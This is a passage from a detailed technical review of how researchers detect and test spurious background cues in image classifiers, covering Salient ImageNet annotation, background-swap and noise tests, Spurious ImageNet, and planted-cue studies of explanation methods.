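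The second class helps annotators rule out patterns unrelated to the feature. Three photographs of otters might all show fur, whiskers and water. If the other three show canoes, annotators can rule out fur and whiskers, leaving water. If they show beavers, all three patterns remain possible. Because the pairs were random, some were bound to be unhelpful in this way, and the annotators had no heatmap to show which pattern the feature responded to.

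Showing two classes also yields two judgements from one task, because the same pattern can be spurious for one class and core for the other.

The form had five questions:

1. Do the six images share a prominent common pattern?
2. How confident are you, from 0 (no confidence) to 3 (strongly confident)?
3. What is the pattern, in a short sentence or a few keywords?
4. Is the pattern part of the first class's object or part of its surroundings?
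5. Is it part of the second class's object or part of its surroundings?

Annotators who saw no common pattern skipped the last three questions. The instructions gave the example that a wheel is part of a car, while a road is part of its surroundings. The questions don't contain the word "spurious", so annotators did not need to understand the concept. Wong and colleagues counted a pattern as spurious for a class if annotators placed it in the surroundings. *Debuggable Deep Networks*, a blog post about the study, swaps the two labels at one point, but the paper has them correct.

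Before counting votes, Wong and colleagues discarded blank answers and removed annotators who had left more than 80% of their tasks blank. They kept a task only if at least three of the five annotators had answered it. They then took a majority vote weighted by confidence. If three annotators see no common pattern, with confidence 1, 1 and 0, and two see a pattern, with confidence 3 and 2, the result is yes by 5 to 2, whereas a simple majority vote would give no. Weighting by confidence is an improvement only if more confident annotators are more often right. Colin and colleagues later found that confidence was a poor guide to how well people understood a feature, although their comparison was between models.

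### Dense and sparse layers in the class-pair study

The study compared a standard ResNet-50's default dense decision layer with a sparse layer fitted to the same deep features. With the sparse layer, annotators identified the shared pattern in 20% more cases and judged a smaller share of the identified patterns to be spurious.

The first result favours sparse layers, probably because the sparse fit tends to keep features with a recognisable pattern, while the dense layer also gives considerable weight to features that mean little to a person. It doesn't mean that people understood the same features better, since each arm had its own random sample of class pairs and the two layers give large weights to different features.

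The second result is harder to interpret. The sparse layer may rely less on the surroundings. It's also possible that the additional patterns annotators recognised were mostly parts of objects, which would lower the spurious share even if the number of spurious patterns stayed the same. For example, if annotators identified 400 patterns in one arm and 480 in the other, and the spurious share fell from 30% to 25%, both arms would have 120 spurious patterns.

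Some descriptions named a specific thing, such as a chain-link fence behind a ballplayer, but across the sparse arm annotators most often described colours and shapes. An answer like "red" is less useful to a developer than "fence", because the colour could come from the object, the background or both.

### Does the class-pair method need a robust model?

Singla and Feizi say that the approach of Wong and colleagues cannot analyse the failures of standard models. Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022) repeat the objection in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* and say that the approach can analyse only robust models.

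This objection is wrong for the class-pair study. Wong and colleagues state in their appendix that they used a standard ResNet-50 in both arms. The procedure does not require adversarial training, because it needs only the weights of the decision layer and the photographs that activate each feature most. The objection may have come from their other experiments, in which they asked annotators to find the pattern behind a misclassification. They used a robust ResNet-50 for those tasks because the tasks relied on feature visualisations.

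Singla and Feizi's other objection, that the six photographs may have several patterns in common, is stronger. Heatmaps would have reduced this problem, and Wong and colleagues could have produced them for a standard ResNet-50 as well, although people might have found them harder to interpret. However, Wong and colleagues' annotators judged the standard network's own features, while annotators for Salient ImageNet judged those of a robust network.

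### The feature-importance formula

To choose features for Salient ImageNet, Singla and Feizi calculated how much each one contributes to a class's score on average:

I_kj = w_kj · φ̄_j(k)

Here w_kj is the weight of feature j for class k, and φ̄_j(k) is the feature's average value over the training photographs that the robust model assigns to class k. Features are ranked from highest I_kj to lowest, starting at rank one, and the top five go to the annotators.

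The small otter network from the beginning gives a weight of 1 to the snout, −0.5 to stripes and 1.5 to water. Suppose these features average 2, 0.1 and 1.8 over all the photographs it classifies as otters. Their importances for "otter" are then 2, −0.05 and 2.7, so an annotator would see the water feature first, even if the network had never made a mistake. Because the decision layer is linear, the importances of all the features, plus the bias, add up to the average score of the class on those photographs.

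An average can hide a cue that is rare but decisive. For example, a fourth feature might respond to a fish in the otter's paws, with a weight of 3. If its value is 2 in one photograph out of 50 and 0 in the rest, its average is 0.04 and its importance is 0.12. In the one photograph with a fish, it adds six points to the "otter" score, more than the snout and water features typically add combined. It would probably never rank in the top five in a network with 2,048 features.

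The formula also considers each class separately, so a feature that adds the same amount to every class can rank first for all of them without affecting any prediction. Wong and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiment on misclassifications by ranking features on the difference between their contributions to the predicted class and to the correct class. That requires two classes to compare, whereas Singla and Feizi wanted a ranking for each class on its own.

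### How annotators labelled Salient ImageNet

Singla and Feizi began with 232 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, because covering all 1,000 would have been expensive. They chose the classes with the highest and lowest accuracy, grouping images by label and by prediction, for both a standard and a robust ResNet-50. Five features per class gave 1,160 class–feature pairs.

The task had two panels. One showed the pictures of the feature, all based on photographs that the robust model assigned to the class. The other described the class with its names, a broader category, a dictionary definition, Wikipedia links and three example photographs. The description matters because the classes include "ruffed grouse" and "potter's wheel", and a worker who doesn't know the object cannot tell what belongs to it.

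Workers decided whether the red area of the heatmaps was on part of the main object, some other object or the background. The instructions gave several examples of each, such as a cougar's nose, a baby in a bassinet and the water behind an albatross. They also had to rate their confidence from 1 to 5 and give a reason. Singla and Feizi rejected short, generic reasons and admitted only workers with at least 1,000 completed tasks and an approval rate of 95% or more.

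A feature counted as spurious if at least three of the five workers chose either "other object" or "background", and as core otherwise. The confidence ratings did not affect the vote. Wang and colleagues give an example of a close vote on a feature of the class "Alpine ibex", a wild goat. Two workers thought that the heatmaps focused on the animal, with confidence 4 and 3. Two chose the background, with confidence 3 and 5, and one chose a separate object, with confidence 5. The two workers who gave confidence 5 wrote that the focus was on a mountain. The label is therefore "spurious" by three votes to two, and weighting by confidence would have given the same result by 13 to 7. Users can't see from the label alone that the vote was close, but the dataset's website displays the individual answers.

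The workers judged 160 of the 1,160 features (14%) to be spurious, and found at least one in 93 of the 232 classes. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seat belt", all five features were spurious. Random guessing cannot explain the low share, because two of the three possible answers count as spurious, and workers who guessed evenly among them would have labelled about 79% of the features that way. If workers tended to choose the main object when the pictures were unclear, that could explain part of the low share, and some spurious features would be labelled "core".

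### Extending the labels to all 1,000 classes

Singla, Moayeri and Feizi repeated the procedure for the other 768 classes, which added 3,840 pairs. Wang and colleagues report that 137 workers did this labelling, averaging about 140 judgements each. The workers judged 468 of the new pairs (12%) to be spurious. This is close to the rate in the original classes, even though Singla and Feizi had selected those classes for unusually high or low accuracy.

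Together with the first 160, this should give 628 spurious pairs, but the published total is 630 out of 5,000. The published accounts don't explain the discrepancy, which makes no practical difference. In 15 classes, all five features were spurious. In 643 classes, annotators found no spurious features among the top five, though these classes may still have some.

These 5,000 pairs required 25,000 answers, which cost about $2,500 at ten cents each. Workers earned about $8 an hour on average, so each answer took about 45 seconds and the five features of a class took almost four minutes. Wang and colleagues estimate that, with a suitable interface, one person could inspect a class in 30 to 40 seconds. That may be realistic for a researcher who knows the task and doesn't have to write down reasons, but relying on one person would remove the protection of five independent votes.

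### Do labels from five photographs apply to more?

An annotator sees five photographs, but the label is supposed to describe what the feature detects throughout the class. In the check described earlier, Singla and Feizi tested whether the labels held for the top 65 photographs, about 5% of a class, and 152 of the 160 spurious features passed.

Singla, Moayeri and Feizi ran a harder check on all 5,000 pairs. They took the 260 photographs with the highest activation, about 20% of the class, and showed workers 15 heatmaps from this range in three panels. They asked whether the focus was consistent within each panel and between panels. Of the pairs, 95.3% passed. The rate was 96.5% for core features and 86.8% for spurious ones, so for roughly one spurious feature in eight, the label may not describe what the feature detects in lower-ranked photographs. Singla, Moayeri and Feizi give the pass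 mark as a majority of the five workers, while Wang and colleagues give it as at least four.

A lower rate for spurious features is not surprising, because an otter's face looks much the same in every photograph, while a feature for its surroundings might respond to ripples in one picture and wet stones in another.

The Salient ImageNet website offers 6,405,835 masks, five for each of ImageNet's 1,281,167 training photographs. Each mask marks the region of a photograph where a feature responds. The workers' check covered only the top fifth of photographs in each class, so about four fifths of the masks come from photographs outside that range. Wang and colleagues warn that core masks may be unreliable for these photographs.

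### Why five features per class are too few

In the first 232 classes, Singla and Feizi found at least 19 spurious features at every rank from one to five, and more at ranks four and five than at ranks one to three. How strongly a feature influences a class's score therefore does not indicate where to stop looking. The annotators stopped at rank five, where spurious features were becoming more common, so there is no reason to expect rank six to be free of them. Singla and Feizi say that a more thorough analysis may need more than five features per class.

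Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their 5,000 labels do not include every spurious feature, mainly because of this limit. To apply the procedure to other datasets, they kept the robust network's features and fitted only a new decision layer, which takes minutes. On UTKFace, which contains more than 20,000 photographs of faces, they inspected 15 features per class instead of five. They found at least one spurious feature for every class, although nobody had designed the dataset to contain spurious correlations.

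## Background cues found in image classifiers and the tests that confirmed them

Annotators who mark a feature as spurious identify what it responds to, but not how much the network's predictions depend on that pattern. Researchers have tested this dependence in several ways, of which explaining a single prediction gives the weakest evidence. Stronger tests compare photographs with and without the cue, or change only the object's surroundings. The clearest evidence that a cue is harmful comes from testing the network on real photographs that show the cue without the object.

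Most tests show either that a cue is necessary for a network's classification or that it is sufficient, but not both. In the small otter network, water was both necessary and sufficient.

### Explanations of single images

Snow behind wolves is a well-known background cue, but the classifier that relied on it was biased on purpose. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) describe the experiment in *Why Should I Trust You?*, where they tested whether explanations help people notice a bad model. They trained a simple classifier to tell wolves from huskies using only 20 photographs, hand-picked so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose. This shows that a classifier can learn such a cue, but not that ordinary wolf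 classifiers do.

The researchers then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken at least one machine-learning course. Eight predictions were correct, but the classifier mislabeled a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. Ten students trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, and 12 mentioned that it might use snow or the background. After the students saw the same photographs with explanations from LIME, the patch-hiding method described earlier, only three trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow.

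The study had no comparison group that answered the questions twice without seeing explanations, so part of the change may have come from looking at the photographs a second time. The task was also easier than a real search, because both errors pointed to the snow.

*LIMEtree* (2020) objects that LIME can hide a patch by filling it with the patch's average colour, which turns a patch of snow into an off-white area that still looks like snow. The classifier's output may then hardly change, so the explanation is unreliable about whether the classifier depends on snow. This matters little for the wolf classifier, because the 60 photographs show its dependence on snow without LIME. When researchers know less about a classifier, the explanation of one image is only a hypothesis that they still have to test on other images.

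### Animals in unusual places

Researchers can also look for photographs of the object away from its usual surroundings. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) gave a commercial image-tagging service three photographs of cows, one on an Alpine pasture and two on beaches. The service labelled the pasture photograph "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For one beach photograph, none of its top five labels named an animal, and for the other it gave "mammal" but not "cow". These examples illustrate the problem, but three photographs are too few to measure it, and the cows on the beaches may have been harder to recognise for reasons other than the background.

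Beery and colleagues' main experiment was much larger. It used a dataset of 57,868 photographs of 15 animal classes, taken at 20 sites in the American Southwest. The photographs came from camera traps, fixed cameras that take pictures when an animal passes, so the background at each site barely changes. They trained a network on photographs from ten sites, then tested it on photographs taken at those sites on other days and on photographs from nine new sites. The network misclassified 19.06% of the animals at the known sites and 41.04% at the new ones. The overall mix of species was similar, so it is unlikely to explain the difference.

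They then repeated the experiment with each photograph cropped to a box around the animal. The error was 8.14% at known sites and 19.56% at new ones. Cropping halved the gap from about 22 percentage points to 11, as expected if the network had used the scenery. But the error on cropped animals was still more than twice as high at new sites. Some cameras used infrared and others a white flash, and a box around an animal includes some of the ground. Cropping also enlarges the animal, which probably reduces the error at both known and new sites.

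This kind of test is realistic because a wildlife charity faces the same change when it moves its cameras. But if its otter classifier got worse at a new river, the charity would not know whether the water, the light or the camera angle caused the drop.

### Swapped backgrounds

Pasting the same object onto different backgrounds removes most of these other differences. For a dataset called ImageNet-9, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, sorted part of ImageNet into nine broad classes, such as dog, insect and fish, with 450 test photographs each. They then made seven altered versions of the photographs:

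- Only-BG-B and Only-BG-T cover the box around the object, the first with black and the second with copies of the nearby background.
- No-FG blacks out only the object itself, so its silhouette remains.
- Only-FG keeps the object and blacks out everything else.
- Mixed-Same, Mixed-Rand and Mixed-Next paste the object onto a background from the same class, a random class, or the next class in a fixed order.

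Their main measure is the background gap:

background gap = accuracy on Mixed-Same − accuracy on Mixed-Rand

Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand images both contain pasted objects, so comparing accuracy on the two should roughly cancel out the damage from cutting and pasting. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet scored 82.3% on Mixed-Same and 76.3% on Mixed-Rand, a gap of 6.0 points. The gap was between 6 and 14 points for the ImageNet-trained networks, and between 13 and 22 points for networks trained on only the nine broad classes. Xiao and colleagues checked whether ImageNet's finer classes or larger number of photographs explained the smaller gaps, but found no evidence for either.

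Networks trained only on pictures with the object removed classified about 40% to 50% of test pictures correctly, compared with 11% for guessing, so the backgrounds contain plenty of information about the class. This shows what a network could learn from backgrounds, but the background gap is better evidence of what normally trained networks do.

Xiao and colleagues searched for the most misleading background for each object. For 87.5% of the objects, they found at least one background that made the network predict the background's class instead of the object's. One insect background did this to 52% of the objects that were not insects. The 87.5% figure is a worst case, and an ordinary change of scene would do far less harm.

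They also estimated that networks require the background for about 35% of the test photographs, meaning that a network classified the original correctly but failed when the object was pasted onto a random background. The pasting itself probably caused some of these failures, because the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 96.2% on the original photographs to 82.3% on Mixed-Same, where the new background still suited the class.

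Sehwag, Oak and colleagues (*Time for a Background Check!*, 2020) ran similar tests on 32 networks with all 1,000 ImageNet classes. When they covered the object with a white patch, ResNet-18, a small network, still classified 0.89% of the photographs correctly, and a much larger network classified 5.88% correctly. Guessing would give 0.1%. When they kept the object and replaced its background with white or a texture, accuracy fell for every network, but less for the stronger ones. More capable networks therefore extract more information from the background but depend on it less, as Xiao and colleagues also concluded. The absolute figures are less certain because the patches sometimes missed part of the object; for example, one ant might still be visible in a photograph of several.

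All of these experiments replace the whole background, so they can't confirm that a network uses a particular thing in it. The Waterbirds dataset is a little more specific, since it shows birds against either water or land. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports results for CLIP, which was trained on 400 million pairs of images and text. CLIP recognised 88.3% of waterbirds against water but only 70.1% against land. It recognised 99.1% of land birds against land and 90.5% against water.

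### Edited images

Once an annotator has named a pattern, researchers can test it by adding it to a photograph. Wong and colleagues did this by hand with two patterns that their annotators had identified as part of the background. The network with the sparse decision layer predicted "ballplayer" when they added a chain-link fence to photographs from other classes, and "snorkel" when they added water.

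The small otter network shows how such an edit works. Suppose a photograph of a badger has a value of 2 for the snout, 2 for stripes and 0 for water. The scores are then 6.1 for "badger" and 1.0 for "otter". Each unit of water adds 1.5 to "otter" and subtracts 1 from "badger", so raising the water feature above 2.04 changes the prediction to "otter", even though the badger is still in the photograph.

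This is stronger evidence than a swapped background because the edit adds one named pattern and leaves the rest of the picture mostly unchanged. A bad edit could cause an error by hiding part of the object, but that would not explain why the network predicts "ballplayer" in particular.

Wong and colleagues present examples and write that they could consistently change the sparse layer's prediction, but they don't give a success rate or say how many edits they tried. They report that the standard dense layer's prediction changed only in some cases. The fence and the water are therefore confirmed cues for the refitted network, but the evidence for the original network is weaker.

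### Noise on labelled regions

Singla and Feizi tested cues on a larger scale by damaging them instead of adding them. Their heatmaps had already marked where each labelled feature responds in a photograph. They used these maps as masks and added random noise:

x′ = x + σ(z ⊙ m)

Here x is the photograph and z is random noise with a different value for each pixel. The mask m has values between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies the two pixel by pixel, so only the marked region receives much noise. σ sets the strength of the noise. At 0.25, the value used for individual features, a person can still easily see what the photograph shows.

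The clearest case is "drake", a male duck. A standard ResNet-50 classified 95.4% of the photographs correctly. Adding noise to any one of the spurious regions, such as the water, lowered its accuracy by at least 41.5 points, while adding noise to any one of the core regions, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6 points. The network apparently recognises these ducks mostly by their surroundings, which nobody would suspect from its test accuracy alone.

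Singla and Feizi found a similar pattern in 34 of the 93 classes with at least one spurious feature. In these 34 classes, noise on some spurious region lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on some core region. This criterion is generous, because a class needs only one such pair among its five features. The drake result is much stronger, because noise on any of the spurious regions lowered accuracy more than noise on any of the core regions.

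They also defined two measures for comparing networks. Core accuracy is a network's accuracy when noise is added to all the spurious regions, so that it has to rely on the core features. Spurious accuracy is its accuracy when noise is added to all the core regions. A network that recognises the object itself should have high core accuracy and low spurious accuracy. To cover several regions at once, they merged the masks by taking the highest value at each pixel.

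None of the four standard networks tested fitted that description. At every noise strength, accuracy fell by about the same amount whether the noise was on the core or the spurious regions. Individual classes differed widely, however. Without noise, one network classified all the photographs of triumphal arches and ostriches correctly. With strong noise on the spurious regions, its accuracy was still about 40% for triumphal arches but almost zero for ostriches.

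Singla and Feizi conclude that the networks do not distinguish between core and spurious regions. They may be right, but similar losses could also occur if noise disrupts a network wherever it appears. Another problem is that the masks come from coarse heatmaps, so a mask for the water around a duck probably covers some of the duck. Large regions also receive more noise in total than small ones, but Singla and Feizi found similar trends when they made the average amount of noise similar.

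Wang and colleagues, including Singla and Feizi, later replaced the noise test, partly because noisy regions make a picture unlike the photographs a network normally sees. Neuhaus and colleagues object that the test does not show whether the cue alone makes the network predict the class.

### Photographs of the cue alone

Neuhaus and colleagues looked for real photographs that contain a cue for a class but not the object itself. They ranked nine million photographs from OpenImages by how strongly a robust network detected the cue. For each cue, they examined the top 625 that the robust network assigned to the class. They kept a photograph only if the object was absent and three standard networks also predicted the class.

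This left between 77 and 179 photographs for each of the three classes the researchers describe in most detail. All four networks classified bird feeders as hummingbirds, graffiti as freight cars, and eucalyptus and other plants as koalas. A feeder is clearly visible in about 15% of the hummingbird training photographs, and part of one appears in another 15%, so a cue can become harmful without appearing in most of a class's photographs. Many of the photographs found for "hummingbird" showed red flowers, probably because OpenImages has few pictures of feeders, and the researchers added some from Flickr.

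Some of these photographs show an object from another ImageNet class. In two of them, bees are sitting on the feeder, and the networks still predict "hummingbird" although "bee" is also a class. One of the koala photographs shows a grasshopper among leaves. The cue can therefore outweigh an object from another class.

Jets of water appear in photographs of both fireboats and fountains, but they are more frequent in the fireboat photographs. The networks therefore associate the jets with fireboats and classify many fountains as fireboats. Unlike the error with graffiti, this one can show up in ordinary test photographs, because "fountain" is also a class.

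These real photographs prove that the cue can be enough to make a network predict the class, without the side effects of editing or noise. Neuhaus and colleagues kept only photographs that all four networks got wrong, so the examples do not show how often this happens, such as what share of bird feeders a network mistakes for hummingbirds.

### The Spurious ImageNet score

Neuhaus and colleagues turned this test into a dataset, Spurious ImageNet, with 100 cues from 100 classes and 75 photographs of each. Two people had to agree that a photograph showed the cue but not the object. At least two of the four networks had to predict the cue's class, which was a looser condition than before.

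A network's score for a class, the separation score mentioned earlier, is the area under the curve, or AUC:

AUC_k = P(p_k(x) > p_k(x′))

where p_k is the predicted probability of class k, x is a random test photograph of the class and x′ is a random photograph of the cue alone. For example, suppose a network gives three real hummingbirds probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and gives two bird feeders 0.6 and 0.2. The hummingbird has the higher probability in five of the six possible pairs, so the score is 0.83. Chance would give 0.5.

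The average over all 100 classes was 0.630 for the robust ResNet-50 and 0.803 for ConvNeXt-L, a larger and more recent network trained only on standard ImageNet. Pretraining ConvNeXt-L on ImageNet-21k, which has many more classes, raised its average to 0.910. This makes sense because some of the cues, including flags, bird feeders and eucalyptus, are themselves classes in ImageNet-21k, so the network has to learn to tell them apart from the objects they accompany. The improvement was uneven, and "flagpole" and "bookshop" remained strongly affected. A network with 89.8% accuracy on ImageNet still averaged only 0.919.

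The scores need careful reading because the dataset contains only photographs that at least two of the four networks had already misclassified. A score therefore measures how a network does on known difficult cases, not on typical pictures of feeders or graffiti. This selection also puts those four networks, and perhaps others built like them, at a disadvantage compared with networks that had no part in it.

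The other reason is that the AUC compares probabilities and ignores the network's prediction. A network could classify every feeder as a hummingbird and still score 1, as long as it gave that class a slightly higher probability when a hummingbird was there. This may also explain why more accurate networks tend to score better here, even though they classified more photographs correctly from the background alone in the tests by Sehwag and colleagues.

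### The same biases in 89 networks

Most of the tests of named cues used only a few networks. To find out how general the biases are, Wang and colleagues compared 89 networks on the 357 ImageNet classes for which annotators had found at least one spurious feature. They did not need new photographs. For each class, they ranked the existing ones by how strongly they show the spurious cues:

s_k(x) = (1/|S_k|) Σ_{j∈S_k} (φ_j(x) − μ_jk)/σ_jk

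S_k is the set of spurious features for class k, and |S_k| is its size. The ranking uses the mean μ_jk and standard deviation σ_jk of feature j over the photographs of class k, so that each feature counts according to how unusual its value is for the class. In the ranking for "otter", photographs with a lot of rippling water come first and photographs of otters on land come last. The spurious gap is a network's accuracy on the ten highest-ranked validation photographs minus its accuracy on the ten lowest-ranked.

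Averaged over the classes, accuracy was between 10 and 30 percentage points lower without the cues, depending on the network. The classes with large accuracy gaps were mostly the same for different networks, with an average correlation of 0.69 between pairs of networks. The gaps also varied about three times as much between classes as between networks. Wang and colleagues conclude that the training data have far more influence on these biases than the training method. If so, researchers can expect many of the cues they find in one network to matter in others.

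The evidence for this is good but slightly less direct than it looks. Nearly all the networks were trained on ImageNet, so they differed greatly in method but very little in training data. The exceptions were versions of CLIP, which did better on photographs without the cues than the general trend predicted. Every network also classified the same 20 photographs of each class. If the otters on land happen to be small or partly hidden, all the networks will do worse on them, and their gaps will be correlated even if none of the networks uses the water as a cue.

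In 15.7% of the classes, or about 56, the networks did worse when the cue was present. In the most striking example, "car wheel", the spurious feature responds to the metal body of a car, and average accuracy was 54.2 points lower on the photographs with the most visible bodywork. This happens because a cue for one class can be a stronger sign of another. Car bodies are a core feature of ImageNet's car classes, so a photograph that shows most of the car leads the network to name the car instead of the wheel. Of the spurious features in the study, 63.8% were core features for some other class.

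Many of these errors are arguably faults in the labels. In the five classes where the cue lowered accuracy most, 80% of the photographs with the strongest cues contained objects from more than one class, compared with 8% of those with the weakest cues. For example, predicting "sports car" for a photograph of a whole sports car is not much of a mistake, even if the official label is "car wheel".

The table lists the cases in which researchers tested a particular cue or setting.

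| Cue | Class | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | Wolf | 60 new photographs, with a classifier biased on purpose | Predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom |
| Pasture | Cow | Three photographs in different places | Named the cow only on pasture |
| Car body | Car wheel | Photographs with the most and least of the cue | Accuracy 54.2 points lower with the cue |
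| Water | Waterbird | Swapped backgrounds | 88.3% correct on water, 70.1% on land |
| Chain-link fence | Ballplayer | Cue added by hand | Sparse layer predicted "ballplayer"; no success rate |
| Water | Snorkel | Cue added by hand | Sparse layer predicted "snorkel"; no success rate |
| Water and other surroundings | Drake | Noise on labelled regions | At least 41.5 points lost, against at most 4.6 for core regions |
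| Bird feeder | Hummingbird | Cue alone | Four networks predicted "hummingbird", even with bees on the feeder |
| Graffiti | Freight car | Cue alone | Four networks predicted "freight car" |
| Eucalyptus and other plants | Koala | Cue alone | Four networks predicted "koala" |
| Water jet | Fireboat | Cue alone | Four networks predicted "fireboat", including for fountains |

### Objects in unlikely settings

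Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, measured how recognition changes as the background becomes less suitable for the object. They removed the objects from 1,137 ImageNet photographs and filled the holes to make empty scenes. They then pasted other objects into some of these scenes, which gave 953,862 pictures.

Their measure of distance between an object and a scene comes from the decision layer. Each class k has a list of weights w_k, and classes that look alike tend to have similar lists. The distance between classes i and k is

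D_ik = 1 − (w_i · w_k)/(‖w_i‖ ‖w_k‖)

which is small when the two lists point in nearly the same direction. Bersch and colleagues standardised and averaged these distances over ten networks. For each scene, they then ranked all the possible objects by their distance from the object that had originally been there.

All 35 models tested became less accurate as the distance grew, losing between about 9 and 19 points from the closest to the most distant pairs. The scenes also carried information by themselves. On average, six representative models correctly named the missing object in 13.3% of the empty scenes. Wrong answers were often classes similar to the correct one.

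Pasted objects can look unnatural, so the researchers checked whether this explained the decline. Size, position and similar properties hardly varied with distance. After the researchers also adjusted for some objects and scenes being harder than others, the average loss from the closest to the most distant pairs fell from 14.5 to 9.9 points. About two thirds of the effect remained, and it appeared in every model. They could not rule out that objects and distant scenes also clash in ways unrelated to meaning, such as lighting direction.

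The decline is an average, and the opposite happened with some backgrounds, especially those showing human surroundings. The decline also depends on measuring distance by visual similarity, since the curves had different shapes when distance was based on language or on a hierarchy of word meanings.

A closer look at a vision transformer showed that in some of its errors, many patches of the picture pointed to the correct object, but the final prediction did not. In these cases, the network had detected the object but lost the information when it combined the patches into one answer. A simple rule that sometimes chose the model's second guess instead raised accuracy by 5.7 points on the pictures used to develop it. In most of the additional errors at large distances, however, few patches pointed to the object.

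### Vision-language models

CLIP, an early vision-language model, was among the 35 models that Bersch and colleagues tested, and it followed the same trend as the rest. Other tests also suggest that CLIP uses the background. CounterAnimal, a dataset described in *SwordBench* (2026), contains real photographs of 45 kinds of animal in usual and unusual surroundings, and CLIP models are significantly less accurate on the unusual ones. This supports the experiments with pasted objects, although real photographs bring back the problem that the unusual ones may be harder in other ways.

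CLIP seems less vulnerable to cues than ordinary classifiers. *From What to How* (2025) tested several versions of CLIP on photographs of cues alone, including 50 cues from Neuhaus and colleagues. CLIP separated these photographs from real examples of the class better than linear classifiers did, and larger versions did better than smaller ones. CLIP had more trouble with ambiguous names, such as "crane", which can mean a bird or a machine, and with writing in the picture.

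Newer vision-language models answer questions about images in words, so researchers test them with questions instead of class scores. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 such models on 124 spurious patterns and found that even the best often relied on the patterns. Extra training on synthetic examples helped with patterns the models had not seen, but lowered their overall performance. *ORIC* (2025) tested 20 models on recognising objects in contexts where they do not belong, and found that this was still a major weakness.

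Cues in these models can be as specific as those in older classifiers. *SpurLens* (2025), which searches for cues automatically, repeatedly lists a teething toy for "baby pacifier". For "gondola", it lists different cues: a flag, a canal and a paddle. Different cues for the same class would make it harder to inspect one model and apply the results to another, as Wang and colleagues suggest doing for networks trained on ImageNet.

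*Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026) tests models on pictures that defy common sense. GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2.5-VL all did poorly at identifying objects that do not usually appear together. On questions about object colours, most models were right only around 30% of the time, perhaps because they answered with the colour an object normally has. This failure is related to reliance on background cues, but it concerns the object itself. The four models date from 2024 and 2025, so the results do not show how the strongest models of late 2026 would do.

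## Cues that people miss

Researchers who add a fence to photographs or collect pictures of bird feeders already have a cue in mind. Someone inspecting a new network usually doesn't, and pictures that help confirm a suspected cue may be much less useful for discovering an unsuspected one. Suppose the wildlife charity's river cameras print a small logo in the corner of each photograph and its woodland cameras do not, so the logo predicts "otter". A developer who suspects the logo can check heatmaps of photographs that have it, but one who doesn't may look only at photographs without the logo, where a heatmap can't highlight it.

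In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted cues in the training data to test whether explanations would reveal them. They found that explanations can reveal a visible cue if the user already suspects it, but are unreliable if the user does not.

### Networks with a planted cue

Each network estimated a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, graded arthritis from a knee X-ray, or recognised ten breeds of dog. The cues were a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes and a blurred background. Each cue appeared with only one class. For example, the tag appeared on the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty.

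To check that a network had learned the cue, the researchers calculated its spurious score:

SC = P( f(x + c) = k | f(x) ≠ k )

Here x is an image without the cue, x + c is the same image with the cue added, f gives the predicted class, and k is the class that the cue accompanied in training. If a network classifies 200 untagged X-rays as something other than "pre-puberty", and adding the tag changes 180 of those predictions to "pre-puberty", the score is 0.9. The researchers called a network spurious if it scored above 0.85 for a planted cue, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for all three cues and every class. This excludes networks that rely moderately on a cue, so in that respect the planted cues should have been easier to detect than many real ones.

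They then tested several kinds of explanation. Heatmaps of a class score mark the pixels that affect the score most. They tested four versions, including SmoothGrad, which averages the heatmap over many slightly noisy copies of the image. TCAV measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept, such as "hospital tag" or "wrist", that the user chooses and illustrates with example images. Training-point ranking lists the training images that most influence the network's error on a given test image.

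### Missed cues and false alarms

Three measures describe how reliable an explanation is:

- The known-cue measure uses images with the cue. It compares the spurious network's explanation with an ideal one that marks only the cue, so a high value is good.
- The cause-for-concern measure uses images without the cue and compares the spurious network's explanation with a normal network's. If the value is high, nothing in the explanation is likely to alert the user.
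- The false-alarm measure makes the same comparison on images with the cue. If the value is high, the explanation may make a normal network look spurious.

For heatmaps, the researchers measured visual similarity and counted 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table gives the range across the four heatmap methods.

| Cue and task | Known cue | Cause for concern | False alarm |
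|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, hand | 0.65–0.81 | 0.35–0.75 | 0.51–0.68 |
| Tag, knee | 0.47–0.76 | 0.32–0.66 | 0.45–0.69 |
| Tag, dogs | 0.71–0.88 | 0.39–0.64 | 0.59–0.73 |
| Blur, hand | 0.13–0.21 | 0.24–0.64 | 0.47–0.51 |
| Blur, knee | 0.13–0.31 | 0.22–0.67 | 0.33–0.58 |
| Blur, dogs | 0.29–0.35 | 0.33–0.71 | 0.47–0.73 |

The heatmaps marked the tag fairly well when it was in the image, but barely marked the blur. They also marked the tag for normal networks, whose predictions hardly depended on it. On the dog photographs, these networks' heatmaps had a similarity of 0.73 to 0.81 with the ideal map of the tag, almost as high as the spurious networks'. A red area on the tag is therefore weak evidence that the network uses it.

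The cause-for-concern results are less clear. Guided Backprop produced all the highest values. For the tag, the other three methods gave only 0.32 to 0.42, which on the researchers' own scale means that the heatmaps of spurious and normal networks differed considerably even without the tag. Adebayo and colleagues still conclude that the heatmaps do not reveal an unknown cue. They may be right, since a person who sees that two heatmaps differ wouldn't necessarily know to look for a tag, but the measure alone isn't enough to determine what a person would notice.

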